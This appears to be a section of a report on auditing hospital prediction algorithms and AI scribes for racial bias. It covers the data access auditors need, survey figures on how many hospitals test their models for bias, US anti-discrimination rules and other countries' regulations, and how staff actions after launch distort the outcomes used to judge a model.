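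An auditor can test whether these errors affect care. For a sample of visits by Black and White patients, a person transcribes the recording and a clinician writes a note from the transcript. The language model then gives advice twice for each patient, once from the scribe's note and once from the clinician's. Suppose the advice changes for 15 of 100 Black patients and 8 of 100 White patients. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points lower for Black patients to 16 points higher, so the auditor would need more visits to rule out chance. The auditor should also have doctors read the cases where the advice changed, since leaving out an allergy matters more than leaving out a filler word. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, argue for audits of scribes that resemble the monitoring of drugs after approval. Repeated checks make sense because a vendor can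 replace the speech software or the language model without changing anything the doctor sees.

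## Who carries out the audit, with what access and under which rules

The vendor knows how it built the model, and the hospital knows how staff use the scores and what happened to patients afterwards. An outside auditor starts without this information, so the access it gets limits what it can check.

### What the auditor needs

| What the auditor needs | Who usually has it | What the auditor cannot do without it |
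|---|---|---|
| Number of training patients by race and site, and exclusions | Vendor | Tell whether a group was too small in the training data |
| Exact definition of the label | Vendor | Compare the label with the goal, or learn how the developer labelled untested patients |
| List of inputs and the treatment of blanks | Vendor | Look for bad measurements and race proxies, or rescore altered records |
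| Every patient's score | Hospital | Check calibration, compare the health of patients with equal scores, or try other cutoffs |
| Decision rule, with a log of overrides | Hospital | Find the step at which flagged patients miss out on care |
| Later outcomes and recorded race | Hospital | Compare errors between groups |

If the vendor refuses to share anything, the hospital can still compare the scores with its patients' later health. That comparison cannot show whether the label, missing input data or a small training group caused a gap, so the hospital would not know what to ask the vendor to fix.

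Some software may store only the alerts, not the scores behind them. The auditor can then still count missed cases (patients who had the outcome but no alert) but cannot work out what a different cutoff would have done. Before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power, the hospital should therefore ask for stored scores, the label's definition and notice of every new version.

The vendor's staff know the model best but gain from a favourable result. Hospital staff know the decision rule, but some of them may have chosen the model. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey that asked hospitals who is accountable for evaluating models. In 2024, 66% named a special committee, 60% department leaders and 41% IT staff. Three quarters named more than one party, and a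 quarter named four. When four parties are accountable, each can assume that another has done the work, so the hospital should name one person who did not choose the model to sign the audit.

### How many hospitals test for bias

In the same survey, 57% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for bias in 2024, up from 44% in 2023. Another 17% had tested some or a few, and 21% answered "don't know". The 2025 survey that Richwine and colleagues used produced no newer figure for bias testing.

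An earlier study by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in 2025 but based on the 2023 survey, found that 44% of hospitals tested for bias and 61% for accuracy, according to a University of Minnesota summary. MedTech Dive quotes the researchers' concern about the other 56%. That group probably includes hospitals that tested only some of their models, because Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues also give 44% as the share that tested all or most models in 2023.

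The national increase hides a widening gap between types of hospital.

| Share testing all or most models for bias | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |
| Hospitals in a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Rural hospitals | 37% | 50% |
| Urban hospitals | 47% | 61% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 45% | 64% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 42% | 45% |

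Independent hospitals made almost no progress, while hospitals in larger systems improved by 16 points. For-profit hospitals reported the highest rate, 83%, but many belong to chains, so one head office's policy may explain many of their answers. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in the Nong study, local testing was more common among hospitals with higher profit margins and those that built their own models. However, most hospitals with predictive AI use models from their health record vendor.

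These figures probably overstate how many hospitals have done the kind of audit described here. One person at each hospital, usually the chief information officer, reported what share of models the hospital had evaluated for bias on its own data. The survey's example of bias testing was checking whether false-positive rates were equal "across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors". A hospital could truthfully answer "all models" after comparing men with women, without looking at race, the label or the decision rule.

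Hospitals also choose which models to test. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that hospitals were less likely to test models for outpatient follow-up and billing than models for clinical care. The 2019 algorithm that predicted cost was an outpatient follow-up tool.

### What published procedures cover

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and colleagues, is the strongest on labels because it has auditors test an algorithm's scores against its goal as well as its label. It also covers how staff use the scores, but its main test is of the scores themselves, so the auditor still has to count which patients get through each later step.

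*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes an audit that is closer to an ordinary accuracy check. The University of California, Davis health system, which has about 160,000 patients, applied the framework to a model that selects people for care management. The team compared predicted with actual emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays by race, gender and neighbourhood. This can show that the model underestimates these events for one group, but no comparison with the label alone can show whether the events are a good measure of need.

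Runquist writes for the leaders who buy and run the tools. Besides the checklist and contract clauses, the proposal specifies which executives make which decisions, sets criteria for keeping race as an input, and offers a lighter version for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. One of its four demands is to build equity into clinical workflows, which include the decision rule. The article is an opinion piece based on existing frameworks, and its evidence is mostly about bias against Black patients.

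Many other procedures exist, but there is little evidence that they work in practice. In *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms* (2023), Cary, Zink and colleagues reviewed 109 articles from 2011 to 2022. Sixteen presented frameworks, only three of which researchers had tried in real clinical settings. Another 45 described applications or tools, nearly all for correcting a model before launch. Only one described a correction that clinicians had used in practice, and only 18 linked to their code. Almost every article reported some success, which may mean that researchers seldom publish failures. Only seven compared methods for reducing racial bias, so the reviewers could not identify the best one.

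An auditor can use these procedures together: the playbook to check the label, a group comparison like the one at Davis to check accuracy, and Runquist's checklist to review the purchase. The auditor would still need to count patients at each step from receiving a score to receiving care.

### The US anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added section 92.210 to the regulations under it. CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the text, which sets out three duties:

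1. A hospital, clinic or insurer must not discriminate through the use of a "patient care decision support tool".
2. It must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
3. It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of these tools.

The rule also applies to paper flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. But it covers only tools that support clinical decisions, so a model that just schedules appointments may fall outside it.

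The law firm DLA Piper (2024) points out that HHS did not require hospitals to identify tools whose inputs measure race only indirectly. This leaves out few tools, because nearly every clinical model uses age or sex, and hospitals must identify those that do. The 2019 algorithm, for example, left out race but included both. A model that uses only the pixels of an X-ray might fall outside the second and third duties, even though such images can reveal race, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

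HHS declined some groups' request to make algorithm developers share liability, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. A hospital is therefore responsible for a model it may not be able to inspect.

Hospitals had until May 1, 2025, to comply with the duties to identify tools and reduce risk. Around that time, the American College of Radiology wrote that HHS's enforcement intentions had become "less clear" because the department had reorganized and removed several compliance resources from its website. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations that dealt with gender identity. Section 92.210 was not among them, and the official notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

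### The end of disparate impact under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. The HHS regulations under it used to cover disparate impact too, where a policy does not mention race but harms one racial group more than others. One example is a race-blind model that predicts cost. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced a final rule that limits its enforcement of Title VI to intentional discrimination.

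The rule took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people. The Supreme Court had already decided in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so patients lose only the possibility that HHS would act for them on that ground.

It is unclear how this change affects section 92.210. LeadingAge stresses that it applies only to Title VI. According to an article from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, disparate impact is a core feature of Section 1557's design, so a hospital could still break that law without intending to. But the same office enforces both laws, and it now considers effects-based liability a misreading of Title VI. An auditor who finds a racial gap should report it as a risk to patients and a possible breach of section 92.210, and leave the legal conclusion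 to a lawyer.

### Disclosure by software developers

Since December 31, 2024, federal certification rules for health-record software have required developers to tell users about the "source attributes" of the prediction tools they supply. According to DLA Piper, HHS meant hospitals to use these disclosures to learn whether a tool relies on race, sex or age. The disclosures help with the first three rows of the access table, but they describe the training data without including it, and a developer can describe its fairness testing without having tested the label.

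The AI disclosure requirement may not last. In late 2025 the office responsible for it proposed removing or revising many of its certification requirements, including this one, and took comments until February 27, 2026. A hospital that wants the information should require it in the contract, which stays binding whatever happens to the rule.

### States, the European Union and the UK

US state laws vary, so an auditor should check the current text in each state where the hospital operates. California's Senate Bill 1120 (2024) bars health insurers from reviewing requests for care with AI that discriminates, directly or indirectly, and requires that regulators be able to inspect the AI. The state's attorney general has also run an inquiry into racial bias in health care algorithms. Texas's House Bill 149 (2025) forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that disparate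 impact alone does not prove intent. Colorado's legislature voted in 2025 to postpone a broader law on discrimination by algorithms.

The EU's AI Act treats many medical AI products as high-risk and requires their developers to examine the training data for bias. Sheppard Mullin's *Healthy AI* gives August 2, 2026 as the general starting date for high-risk systems, with some deadlines in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027, or to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Buyers should ask each vendor which date applies to its product.

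In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination, which resembles the disparate impact standard that HHS has dropped from Title VI. The UK does not yet have a separate law on medical AI, but a national commission published recommendations for regulating AI in health care in September 2026. That month, *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026), from the independent NHS Race and Health Observatory, called for the health service to involve patients from diverse communities early. *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (Bone, 2026) reports that the Observatory also wants anti-racism requirements to be mandatory. Hospitals do not have to follow any of these recommendations.

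### Checks after launch

Once staff act on a score, they change the outcomes that an auditor would use to judge it. Suppose a model predicts which patients will be readmitted within a month. It flags 200 Black and 200 White patients and correctly gives each a 30% risk, so 60 in each group would return without help. A nurse's phone call halves the risk, but the nurses reach 180 of the White patients and only 120 of the Black patients.

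| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Would return without help | 60 | 60 |
| Returns that the calls prevent | 27 | 18 |
| Actual returns | 33 (16.5%) | 42 (21%) |

The scores were right, and the fault was that nurses reached fewer Black patients. An auditor who compared the scores with the actual returns would wrongly conclude that the model exaggerates everyone's risk, especially White patients'. If the developer retrained the model on these outcomes and its inputs included a race proxy, White patients would score 16.5%, below a 20% cutoff, and lose the calls that had kept many of them out of hospital.

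Scores can also change who gets tested. At the invented hospital, the model flags 60 of the 100 infections in each group. Before the model, doctors found 80% of infections in White patients and 60% in Black patients. Now every alert leads to a blood culture, so doctors find all 60 flagged infections in each group. Of the 40 unflagged infections in each group, they still find 32 in White patients and 24 in Black patients. The recorded false-negative rate is therefore 32 out of 92, or 35%, for White patients and 24 out of 84, or 29%, for Black patients, although the true rate is 40% for both. The model seems to work better for Black patients because doctors overlook more of the infections it misses in that group.

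The best protection is a silent period before launch, in which the software calculates scores but staff cannot see them. The scores cannot affect outcomes during those months, so the outcomes give a baseline for later audits, but patients wait longer for any benefit. After launch, testing a random sample of unflagged patients and assigning places by lottery can provide some of the same evidence. Staff should also record who received help, because the auditor can interpret the table above only by knowing how many patients the nurses reached.

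The auditor should repeat the checks on fixed dates and after any new model version, new cutoff, change in forms or cut in staff. In 2024, 58% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored all or most of their models after launch, though this monitoring may not have included checks for racial gaps. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites work in which hospitals monitored models only in retrospect, without adequate ways to detect bias or declining accuracy.

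### Cost to small hospitals

Small hospitals may not be able to afford an audit, as their low testing rates suggest. AMIA (2026), the US association for medical informatics, lists poor infrastructure, gaps in staff skills and weak governance among the barriers to responsible AI. Section 92.210 does not exempt small organizations, but HHS considers their size and resources when judging whether their efforts were reasonable, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

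Money alone would not let every hospital compare racial groups. Many of the smallest rural hospitals have fewer than 25 beds and would need many years to collect 100 cases of sepsis in one racial group. These hospitals can still ask the vendor how the label is defined and record which flagged patients get care, which takes staff time but no statistician. The group comparison has to use pooled data from the vendor or a network of hospitals. Nong suggests technical-assistance centres as a model for helping hospitals, and *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health sector has asked HHS for help with evaluating AI tools.

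### Privacy and trade secrets

An audit links patients' race to their illnesses, and a leak of those records could harm them. The hospital can keep the records on its own computers, remove names and addresses, and let the auditor take away only tables. Hospitals often blank out table cells with very few patients so nobody can recognize an individual. This hides the groups an audit most needs to examine, so the hospital's committee should see the full tables even if some cells are blank in the public version. The EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process data on race to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

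Vendors object that disclosure would help competitors. This is a fair reason to withhold code and the exact weight of each input, but a poor one for withholding the label's definition, which usually fits in a sentence or two and which every buyer needs to use the score properly. A vendor can also rescore altered records itself and return the results, or let an auditor see documents under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor refuses all of these, the hospital should consider that it will be held responsible for any discrimination, while the vendor probably will not.

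### Legal risk in using race

Some hospitals may fear, with some reason, that looking at race at all invites a lawsuit or an investigation. HHS (2026) announced in September that its investigators had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 in admissions to Duke University's medical school. The new Title VI rule also removed a provision that let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

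But measuring a gap by race is different from deciding care by race. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it looks for intentional discrimination. If a hospital finds a gap, keeps the results quiet and continues using the model, investigators could use that as part of their evidence. A hospital would also have trouble showing that it had made reasonable efforts under section 92.210 if it never looked for gaps.

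The legal risk is highest for repairs that treat patients differently by race, such as cutoffs that differ by racial group. A hospital should get legal advice before adopting one of these repairs or adding race as an input to the algorithm. Changing the outcome the algorithm predicts, replacing a faulty oximeter, lowering a cutoff shared by all patients, or adding places to a programme uses race only to find the problem.
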